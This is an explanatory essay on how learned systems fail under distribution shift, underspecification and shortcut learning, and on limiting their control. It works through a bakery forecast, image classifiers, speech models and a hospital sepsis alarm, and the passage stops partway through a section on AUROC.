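# Learned systems outside their training data: distribution shift, unmodelled nuance and bounded control

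## What a learned system takes from its data, and what limiting its control means

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written out by a programmer. To build a modern spam filter, developers collect messages that people have already sorted into junk and ordinary mail, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches the sorting. Image classifiers, hospital alarms, driverless cars and chatbots all use some version of this method. It works well as long as new cases resemble the examples, but often they do not. Spammers change their wording, or a hospital buys a new scanner. A difference between the data used to train a system and the data it receives in use is called *distribution shift*.

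People who run a learned system can try to improve its predictions, and they can also restrict what it may do with them, whatever their quality. *Bounded control* means deliberately limiting where, when, how far or with whose approval a system may act.

### Fitting a model and scoring it

Take a bakery whose owner must decide at nine each morning how many more loaves to bake. The owner has records of 1,000 trading days. Each record holds some inputs, written x: the forecast temperature, and whether customers rushed in during the first hour. It also holds the outcome, y: whether the day turned out busy or quiet. A model is a formula, f, that turns x into a guess at y and contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function, ℓ, puts a price on each wrong guess. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the n examples,

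(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

as small as possible. The bakery might need three parameters, while a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions. In the language model's case x is a stretch of text and y is the word that follows.

A low average on those 1,000 days proves little, because a program that stored the days and looked up the answers would score perfectly and be useless on a new day. Developers therefore hold some examples back. The owner might fit the model on 800 days picked at random and score it on the other 200. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. When many teams compete on the same held-out set, the set becomes a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmark scores as the dominant method for evaluating models.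 On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy.

Suppose the bakery's model gets 180 of the 200 held-out days right. Its score is 90%, with a margin of about four percentage points either way, which accounts only for chance in which days were held out. The owner shuffled a single set of records and split it into the 800 days and the 200 days, so both come from the same source. Next year's days are not in those records, so the margin does not account for how they might differ.

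Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this same-source assumption a contract that deployment often breaks, and writes the consequence as

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ.

R_P is the expected loss on the source that supplied the training data, R_Q is the expected loss in use, and Δ is the change in expected loss from R_P to R_Q. The held-out score estimates R_P but does not by itself provide an estimate of Δ.

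Textbook methods leave out Δ. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) point out that standard techniques assume training and test data have the same distribution, although probably any analysis of real-world data suffers from some mismatch between the two. Their example is an email filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam may have changed.

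Without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee that Δ is small, and Zhao gives a short proof. Suppose some inputs, such as days above 35 degrees, occur in use but never in the training data. Imagine two towns whose customers behave identically on every cooler day and in opposite ways above 35 degrees. Records of the cooler days look the same in both towns, so any training procedure produces the same model for both, and on each hotter day that model is wrong in one of them. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states more generally that, with no assumption about how the two datasets differ, meaningful prediction on the new one is not feasible. The argument rules out guarantees, but a model may still succeed. If demand in real towns rises smoothly with temperature, a model fitted on cooler days may do well at 36 degrees, though only a test at that temperature can show whether it does.

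### Three kinds of shift

Since some assumption is unavoidable, it helps to write the data in pieces and ask which piece has stayed put. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome, and it splits as

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x).

P(x) is how often each kind of morning occurs, and P(y | x) is how often a morning of that kind leads to a busy day.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, hot days made up 10% of the bakery's records but make up 60% of days in a hot summer, while customers behave on hot days as they always did. The same model can still make more errors overall. If it errs on 30% of hot days and 5% of other days, its error rate rises from 7.5% in testing to 20% in the hot summer.

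Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, argues that a model with the true P(y | x) needs no correction for covariate shift. For example, a smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the cancer risk of a given smoking habit. Covariate shift harms models that are only roughly right, because training fitted them to the days that were common in the training data. One remedy weights each training example by the new frequency of its inputs divided by the old frequency, so each hot day counts six times (60% over 10%) and each other day about 0.44 times. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that unless the two distributions are close, these weights make the estimate wildly variable, since a few old examples must stand in for most of the new ones.

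The same joint distribution also splits as P(y) P(x | y). Under *label shift*, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not, so outcomes become more or less common while the inputs that accompany each outcome keep the same distribution. Suppose 20% of the recorded days were busy, and a first-hour rush occurred on 80% of busy days and 10% of quiet ones. A rush then meant a busy day two times in three (0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08)). If holiday visitors make half of all days busy and the rush rates stay the same, a rush means a busy day eight times in nine (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05)). The old model then underestimates demand every morning. If the owner knows the new share of busy days, the same arithmetic corrects the forecast without retraining.

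Label shift is a reasonable assumption when the label causes the features. It fits a model that predicts demand from early customers, because they are an effect of a busy day. It fits poorly when the feature is temperature, because weather affects demand rather than resulting from it. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a medical example. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is the natural model when a disease becomes more common.

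In *concept shift*, the right answer for a given input changes. Suppose a new supermarket across the road from the bakery opens at ten each day. The morning temperatures and first-hour rush stay the same, but the bakery loses its afternoon trade. An owner who monitored only the inputs would miss the change, which shows up in the outcomes once loaves are left unsold.

In practice, shifts rarely occur one at a time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) holds that in healthcare, several parts of P(x, y) change together more often than not, and that a correction designed for covariate shift alone or concept shift alone cannot handle the combination. The names of the three types of shift are best taken as claims about what has stayed fixed. Each claim needs support from outside the model, such as a known cause or new outcome data.

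### Rare cases and unmodelled nuance

A system can also fail on a detail that already existed when its training data was collected. A *rare case* is a situation so infrequent in the training data that it had little effect on what the model learned. *Unmodelled nuance* is a broader term for any detail that changes the right decision but is missing from, or too weakly represented in, the system's inputs, labels or goal. It has three causes that need different repairs.

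Sometimes the detail is not in the inputs. A street market comes to the bakery's square on one Thursday in four, and the records have no column for it. Suppose that market Thursdays are busy 90% of the time and other Thursdays 30%. A well-fitted model will put the chance at 45% every Thursday (0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30), which is the correct average and wrong for every actual Thursday. A thousand more days of the same records would leave it at 45%. Storkey's chapter writes such a hidden factor as r and averages over it, and the formula shows how the missing detail turns into a shift:

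P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, r) P(r | x), summed over the values of r.

If the council makes the market weekly, the true P(r | x) for Thursdays rises to 90%. This is concept shift relative to the model's inputs, even though customers' habits have not changed.

In other cases the inputs contain the detail but the labels or the goal omit it. The bakery's till records sales, not demand, so a day when the shelves emptied by noon can look quiet in the records. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room with a vase in the way. The robot's camera may show the vase clearly, but the reward includes no penalty for breaking it, and the designers cannot list every breakable thing in advance. Labels from many people bring a related problem. Developers train chatbots partly on human choices between pairs of answers, and Zhao warns that a majority label may hide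 serious harm to a minority, and that averaging the disagreement can erase the structure that matters most.

The remaining cause is rarity. If a particular traffic sign appears in 5 of 100,000 training images, a model that misses it every time loses only 0.005 percentage points of accuracy. Training therefore does little to correct the error, and the error barely affects the score on a test set drawn from the same images.

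These failures can be hard to tell apart from outside. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three reasons why a car might misread a sign. A Chinese sign is outside the intended conditions for a car built for the European market. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training images hardly covered it. The images may have covered a third sign adequately, but the model still missed it because its developers tuned training for the best overall score. More images would help with the rare sign but might not help with the third.

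Many rules may also fit the training examples equally well, so the examples do not determine which one the system learns (*underspecification*). Some of these rules may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right.

### Systems that read while they work

The common saying that a model "knows only its training data" is nearly exact for the bakery's three-parameter formula. It needs more care with foundation models, the large networks that developers train on a broad mixture of text, images or other data and then adapt to many tasks. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) write that even the largest "remain fundamentally bounded by their training data" and can still give confident wrong answers in unfamiliar conditions. The quoted claim is right in the sense that training sets the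 parameters, which determine what the model does with any input.

Training gives a system more than a store of examples, though. Zhao reviews experiments in which a small network trains on part of an addition table that wraps round like a clock face. The network first memorises the sums in its training set and fails on the rest. Much later in training, it gets nearly all the unseen sums right because it has learned to compute the rule. The unseen sums come from the same table, so this involves no distribution shift, but the network does produce correct answers that were not in its examples.

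Current systems also take in new facts after training. A language model's x includes the user's instructions, any attached documents and the results of any searches it runs. Someone who pastes the council's market calendar into the request supplies the column missing from the bakery's records without changing any of the model's parameters. A few worked examples in the request can also convey a local rule or a format, which researchers call in-context learning. Zhao compares such a request to a tiny dataset from the new conditions. Retrieval adds information on a larger scale by fetching relevant passages from an outside store. Yang and colleagues describe one such store of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and report that a larger, more varied collection left fewer situations uncovered.

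This repairs missing inputs if somebody supplies the right ones and the model uses them properly, but neither is certain. Yang and colleagues cite work in which irrelevant retrieved passages made answers worse. They also cite a study of models that handle both images and text, in which in-context learning suffered when the examples in the request differed in kind from the case at hand. The same-source assumption also becomes harder to check. A bakery owner can look through 1,000 days of records, but the training mixture of a foundation model is usually opaque, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far a new task is from the training data. A good benchmark score may mean that the model copes with novelty, or that the benchmark resembles something in the mixture.

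### Five questions about control

A forecast on the owner's screen and a forecast wired to the ovens can be equally accurate, but their mistakes have different consequences. Amodei and colleagues made this distinction in a 2016 paper that divided accident risk into five research problems, including distribution shift. They argued that systems that only recommend have relatively little power to do harm, while systems that act directly can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. Bounded control concerns how predictions lead to actions. It covers the conditions under which the system may act, which actions it may take, how large they may be, whether they can be undone, and who must approve them.

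An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of places, weather, hours and roads in which its makers intend it to operate. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims hold only inside this domain, and that detecting when a vehicle has left it is not simple in a complex environment. For example, the point at which fog becomes too thick is harder to mark than the edge of a city on a street map.

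The easiest limit to write down is usually which actions the system may take. For example, the bakery's model may set the size of the second batch but may not change prices. In software, the strict form of this limit is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs.

The size of an action is easy to limit when it has a natural unit, such as loaves, and difficult when it has none. Amodei and colleagues considered giving a machine a general "budget" of impact on its surroundings and found that the hard part was measuring impact. A spinning fan counts as constant change or as no change, depending on how a designer describes the room. By one standard measure of influence, a button that cuts the power to a million homes hardly counts, because it offers only a single yes-or-no choice.

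Designers can give a system more freedom within its limits when its mistakes can be undone. A quadcopter high above the ground can try out manoeuvres because a person or another program has time to rescue it. Near the ground, a *fallback controller*, a simpler and well-understood program, can take over and make it climb. Amodei and colleagues note that such hard-coded rescues work when only a few things can go wrong and designers know what they are, but that a machine running a power grid may have too many possible failures to list. Stopping is not always safe either, for example while carrying a heavy box.

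Requiring a person's approval helps with cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but it takes time. The system may need too many decisions, or need them too fast, for anyone to judge them. It can instead refer only the doubtful cases to a person. This is a form of *abstention*, which means declining to answer or act and passing the case to someone else. But the system must be able to recognise doubtful cases, and distribution shift weakens that ability. Amodei and colleagues describe speech recognisers, trained on clean recordings, that did very badly on noisy ones while often reporting high confidence.

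None of these limits improves a forecast. Suppose the owner lets the model schedule up to 120 extra loaves a day. After the supermarket opens, customers want 40 and the model still schedules 100. The cap permits this, and 60 loaves go to waste. But the cap does ensure that waste from the second batch never exceeds 120 loaves a day, however wrong the model becomes. Retraining on recent days would correct the forecast without changing the model's permissions. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing dataset shift, likewise lists recalibrating or retraining a model for a new data source separately from restricting its deployment if it does not carry over well enough.

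A limit can do harm even when the model is right. On carnival day the model correctly forecasts demand for 300 extra loaves, but the cap holds it to 120 and customers leave with nothing. A limit that depends on learned judgement can also fail through the same shift as the model. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a safety check that relies on a vision system to judge whether a route is clear, which may fail silently on data unlike the system's training data. The cap of 120 loaves avoids this risk because it needs only a correct count.

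## Image classifiers with equal test scores that behave differently on new data

Developers rely on held-out scores to choose between models, and they usually treat models with equal scores as interchangeable. To test this practice, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) trained the same image classifiers many times and compared the copies on unfamiliar pictures. The copies had nearly identical scores on the held-out test but differed considerably on some of the unfamiliar pictures, and the held-out scores barely predicted which copy would do better there.

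### Eighty classifiers from two recipes

Training a neural network involves several random choices. The parameters usually start at random values, for instance, and the training examples come in random order. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so changing the seed produces a different model from the same code and data.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their random seed. The team also took a single larger classifier, Big Transfer (BiT), which had already been trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of some 300 million images. They fine-tuned 30 copies of it (trained them further) on ImageNet, using different seeds and three ways of setting the initial values.

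The team then ran two stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour instead of sampling more of the same data. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's test pictures with damage such as pixelation or simulated snow. ObjectNet is a set of crowdsourced photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table shows the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points. The ImageNet-C results are for the strongest of five levels of damage.

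| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Researchers already knew that average scores fall on damaged pictures. The new result was how much the copies differed from one another, shown by the figures in brackets. The ResNet copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on undamaged ones. A copy one standard deviation above the average classifies 22.1% of the pixelated pictures correctly and a copy one below classifies 17.3%, although the two may tie on ImageNet. A developer could not have picked the better copy from its ImageNet score, because the correlations between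 scores on ordinary and damaged pictures were weak and their margins of error all included zero.

The result on ObjectNet was milder. The spread in accuracy was about twice that on the ordinary test set for ResNet-50 and five times for BiT, but it was still half a percentage point or less. Models with similar average accuracy can still make different mistakes. Two ResNet copies gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. Part of that rise is expected, because models that are usually wrong can be wrong in many different ways. D'Amour and colleagues therefore tested whether the copies' accuracies varied more than they would if errors fell at random. They did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50) but not on ImageNet (p = 0.203).

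### Retina cameras, skin types and an epidemic

The medical experiments are closer to a real decision, because nobody would install a classifier that is right on 9% of its pictures. One model detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies that differed only in their random starting values at fine-tuning, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these images than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference was still statistically significant after allowing for sample size (p = 0.007).

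The team also compared the calibration of two of the copies. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the eyes given a 30% risk turn out to be diseased. The two copies had nearly the same calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the fifth. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed risk could refer different people depending on which copy it received. If a vendor retrains such a model, the clinic has reason to repeat its own tests, even if the data, code and headline score are unchanged.

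The evidence from a second medical model, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Across ten copies of the model, accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall. Sampling noise could explain the variation for one of the two types that stood out (p = 0.29). It was a less likely explanation for the other (p = 0.03), but the team had looked at several skin types and called the analysis exploratory.

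D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic example needs no neural network and has only two parameters. In a common model of an epidemic, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where N is the population, S the number still susceptible, β the transmission rate and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to N and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts fix that difference and leave β and D themselves open.

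Suppose cases grow by about 22% a day, which puts β − 1/D at 0.2. An infectious period D of ten days with a transmission rate β of 0.3 fits this growth, and so does a period of two days with β = 0.7. In a city of a million people, the first pair implies a peak of about 300,000 people infected at once, and the second a peak of about 45,000. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so its form was exactly right, but they still got fits that matched the early curve and had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fit they got depended on the value of D at which the search began. Epidemiologists choose between such fits using outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

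### Shortcuts and ties

The image classifiers and the epidemic fits are both cases of underspecification, because the training data did not determine which model training would produce. Underspecification is easy to confuse with a related problem, in which the training data favour a shortcut.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which cars mostly appear in cities and birds in nature. Suppose a rule based on shape is right 90% of the time everywhere. A rule based on background, which labels anything in front of greenery a bird, is right 95% of the time on the training photographs but 30% of the time in a new place, where pigeons sit on pavements and cars stand under trees. Training minimises average error, so it selects the background rule. That rule also scores higher on the held-out photographs, 95% to 90%, because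 they come from the same source, even though the shape rule would be far more accurate in the new place.

A model that uses both clues does no better on the training data than one that uses only the background. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 14% of the training photographs. The background rule is right on 9.5% of all the training photographs in these disagreements and the shape rule on 4.5%, so the most accurate policy on the training data is to follow the background whenever they conflict.

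*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with nearly this design. Shape determines the label, but colour often matches it too. The experimenters raised the rate of matching in the training data from 50% to 98% and reversed it in the test data. As the rate rose, a model trained in the ordinary way reached almost 99% accuracy on its training data and fell to 14% on the reversed data. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both. D'Amour and colleagues cite a real example from medicine, a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous.

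In all these cases the training data favour the shortcut, so changing the seed should not help. If the background rule's training accuracy were lowered to 90%, the data would no longer favour either rule, and the random start could decide between them. Some copies would then score 90% in the new place and others 30%, and a developer could not tell them apart by testing on held-out photographs from the old source. This is a pure case of underspecification, and the fifty ResNet copies showed a much weaker version of it.

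How much a model relies on a shortcut can depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation between a version's tendency to link a profession with "he" or "she" and the real share of women in that profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

When the shortcut fits the data better than the intended clue, somebody has to change the data or remove the shortcut. When both fit equally well, one of the trained copies may already use the intended clue and be as accurate as the others on ordinary test images, but it is hard to identify. Teney and colleagues trained sets of models under a constraint that forced each to rely on different features, and obtained several that gave the same answers on most training and validation images. They conclude that choosing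 among such models takes knowledge from outside the dataset. For example, shape is the right clue for birds, but colour may be better for traffic signs.

### A ceiling on the error

Theorists have tried to say how bad the error on new data can get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result. Let S be the source of the training data and T the new source, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a rule h on each. For every rule in the class that training can choose from,

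ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term on the right is the ordinary error, which a held-out test estimates. The second measures how far apart the sources are. Any two rules in the class disagree with each other at some rate on S and at some rate on T, and half of d is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of rules. Counting disagreements doesn't require the right answers, so unlabelled photographs from the new place are enough to estimate this term. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on S and T that any one rule in the class achieves. If λ is large, no rule in the class works well in both places.

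If the class contains only the shape and background rules, they disagree on 14% of photographs in the old place and, assuming their mistakes are again independent, on 66% in the new one, so the distance term is 0.52. The shape rule errs 10% of the time in each place, so λ is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The ceiling on error in the new place is therefore 0.05 + 0.52 + 0.20 = 0.77 for the background rule, whose true error there is 0.70, and 0.82 for the shape rule, whose true error there is 0.10.

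So the bound holds, but the rule with the smaller bound is the wrong one to use. The distance and λ are the same for every rule in the class, so the bounds differ only through ordinary error, which is what led training to the background rule. The bound also doesn't determine how far below it a model's error will be.

Estimating the distance from a finite sample adds a further term, 4√((2d′ log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each source, d′ measures the flexibility of the class and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a simple class with d′ = 10, 10,000 photographs from each place and δ = 5%, this term is about 0.57. Terms of this size can easily push the total above 1, and a bound above 1 is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. The bound is more useful for identifying the conditions needed for low error on new data.

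Measuring λ also requires some correct labels for the new data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, no algorithm can do without them. One of its examples uses numbered points spaced along a line, where the odd-numbered points are training data, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are new data, all labelled 1. The available rules are cut-offs that assign 1 to points on the left and 0 to points on the right.

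The training points and the new points interleave, so the distance between the two sets is tiny. No point has two different labels, so the example strictly meets the definition of covariate shift. Each set has a perfect cut-off, but the best one for the training points misclassifies almost every new point. The assumption that the same input keeps the same label is weak when no input recurs exactly, and two photographs are practically never identical.

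This also limits a popular family of methods that Zhao describes, which train a network to represent images so that a second classifier cannot distinguish old ones from new. This training shrinks the distance term but cannot create labels for regions where the old source had none, and in the example with the points, the inputs already matched almost perfectly. A modest number of labelled examples from the new source does help. Ben-David, Blitzer and their co-authors derived how to balance a few new labels against many old ones. In a test on classifying opinions in text, an intermediate balance did better than using either set alone or weighting all examples equally.

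### What reweighting costs

Reweighting corrects for covariate shift, as when each hot day in the bakery's records counted six times, but it relies heavily on a few examples when the new conditions were rare in the training data. Suppose night scenes make up 1% of 10,000 training photographs but 50% of the photographs the classifier sees in use. Each of the 100 night photographs then counts 50 times (50% over 1%), and each of the 9,900 day photographs counts about 0.505 times (50% over 99%).

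The weighted set has the right mix, but it holds less information than its size suggests. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would yield about the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 10,000² / 252,525 ≈ 396.

If the training set has no night photographs, the weight would be 50% divided by zero, and no weighting of the other photographs can teach the classifier what a street looks like after dark.

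Reweighting can also stop a model from learning a known shortcut. In the bird example, the background misleads on 5% of the training photographs and on 70% of those in the new place. Counting the misleading photographs 14 times and the others 0.32 times lowers the background rule's weighted accuracy to 30%. The shape rule stays at 90%, so training now selects it. The weighting reduces the effective sample from 10,000 photographs to about 1,000. It also requires someone to mark which training photographs mislead and to know how much more often such photographs occur in the new place.

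Without such knowledge, reweighting can make results worse. In the impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that a learner cannot tell apart using its labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones. Reweighting greatly improves the result on one task in each pair and badly damages it on the other.

### Old scores as a guide to new ones

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers still scored lower on it. ImageNet-V2 is now one of many benchmarks.

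In 2021 *Accuracy on the Line*, by John Miller and colleagues, reported that accuracy on old and new data rose together across a wide range of models. The pattern held on variants of ImageNet, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras, among others. If this pattern always held, a developer could pick the model with the best score on the old data.

This does not contradict the results from the fifty ResNet copies. Miller's team compared models whose ordinary accuracies differed widely, whereas those of the ResNet copies differed by a fraction of a point, so the trend predicts almost no difference between the copies on new data. A correlation across a wide range of models helps little in choosing among the best ones. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found the same difficulty among 3,000 network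 designs. The designs' ordinary accuracy spanned 1.39 points on average, while their accuracy on shifted data spanned 3.80 points on average and 11.85 points in the worst case. The range on shifted data widened as the damage to the pictures grew more severe.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question the trend itself in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 classifiers on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on the whole fifth collection had a correlation of +0.86. The researchers then searched the new images for a subset on which the relation reversed, and found one with 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the collection, and a correlation of −0.60. For the overall correlation to be positive, accuracy on the remaining quarter must have risen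 steeply with ordinary accuracy. The models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

The team was looking for a reversal, so it matters that they checked the subset on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the hardest images showed roughly none. The size of the reversing subset varied widely. In PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings and sketches, it covered only 6% of the new images. Because the search requires the correct labels, a hospital could use it to learn that such patients exist in a labelled collection, but not to identify them in advance.

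A possible explanation is that most benchmarks never test for reliance on the shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived the conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance, and showed that the upward trend disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the trend. In the bird example, a classifier that relies on the background would still score well in a second city where greenery predicts birds equally well. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to turn the correlation negative.

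Some researchers have tried to predict a model's accuracy on new data without any labels, for instance from its average confidence or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, including ImageNet-V2. Most methods worked well on artificial damage, such as blur, but generally failed on natural shifts, such as a change of camera location.

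Digital damage can still help choose which pictures to test physically. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, studied pictures rephotographed from a screen or a print. They ranked the pictures by how badly 44 classifiers performed on digitally damaged versions. Physically testing the riskiest 20% found, on average, 67% of the failures on mild screen recaptures and 45% of those on mild print recaptures. Ranking by the classifiers' confidence on the clean pictures found 58% and 36%.

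### Whether more data removes the problem

The newest foundation models do well on some tests designed to differ from their training data. This gives some support to the view that these problems come from small datasets, and that a model trained on enough data will have seen cases such as pigeons on pavements. Olawale Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, describes a trend in the field to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

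The bird example shows when the reply works. After adding ten million more photographs from the old source, the background rule still scores 95% and the shape rule 90%. Each photograph added from the new place lowers the background rule's average accuracy. Once these make up about 8% of the training set, that average drops below 90% and training selects the shape rule. More varied data therefore helps if it includes cases where the shortcut fails.

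The table of eighty classifiers partly supports the reply. BiT, with its 300 million extra images, got 55.5% of pixelated pictures right against 19.7% for ResNet-50, and it got twice as many ObjectNet pictures right. BiT is also a larger network, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the extra data. Copies of BiT varied less than copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures, but more than twice as much on pictures with altered contrast. All 30 BiT copies began from a single pre-trained network, so the experiment could not measure any differences that repeating the pre-training would have produced.

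The most direct evidence on a recent model comes from a September 2026 speech-recognition study, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy fine-tuned a pre-trained speech model six times on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. Every run started from the same parameters, so the seed affected only such things as the order of the examples. The share of words transcribed wrongly differed between the best and worst runs by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook speech and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The run with the best audiobook score was the worst on Common Voice.

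Ginjala and colleagues then varied the amount of training data. Going from 100 to 460 hours of the same clear speech increased the variation between runs by 37%. Adding more varied recordings, for a total of 960 hours, reduced it. Changing the seed moved the measured gaps between groups of speakers more than a large change in audio compression did on 23 of 30 measures at 460 hours and on 6 at 960 hours. They could not separate the effect of variety from that of volume, and neither training set approaches industrial scale, but their results still fit the arithmetic of the bird example.

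Deliberately adding awkward cases to the training data can make a model worse on ordinary ones. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models that handle images and text on a growing share of pictures containing misleading clues. Both models improved on kinds of misleading clue that were not in their training data, but got worse on ordinary pictures.

Comparing two systems takes more evidence when results vary between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues this for medical imaging, where two runs of the same model can show a significant difference. Ginjala and colleagues quantified the effect for their 460-hour speech model, using the gap in word error rate between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. Two systems, each trained once, must differ by more than 0.30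 on that measure before the difference exceeds what a new seed could produce.

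## A sepsis alarm moved from hospital to hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Patients tend to do better the earlier they get antibiotics and fluids, but the first signs are vague and easy to miss. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released a model that scans those records and warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Almost none of them had supplied its training data, so nearly every installation exposed the model to distribution shift, as the unfamiliar pictures did for the image classifiers.

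### How the alarm works and how researchers score it

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) describe the first version as a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient, such as laboratory results and medication, and converts the total into a score, here from 0 to 100. Epic fitted it to records from three health care organisations. The software updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

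*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test, which covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, 843 of which involved sepsis.

*Sensitivity* is the share of sepsis cases that the alarm catches, here 843 / 2,552 = 33%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis for whom no alarm sounds, here 83%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 843 / 6,971 = 12%. Staff would have had to check about eight patients with alarms to find one case.

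All three figures depend on the threshold, but a fourth measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 30 and 8, and three without it score 5, 10 and 20. The patient with sepsis scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores average 0.5.

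AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but many patients who used to reach the alert threshold of 6 would no longer trigger an alert. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, which has a large effect on the share of alarms that are correct.

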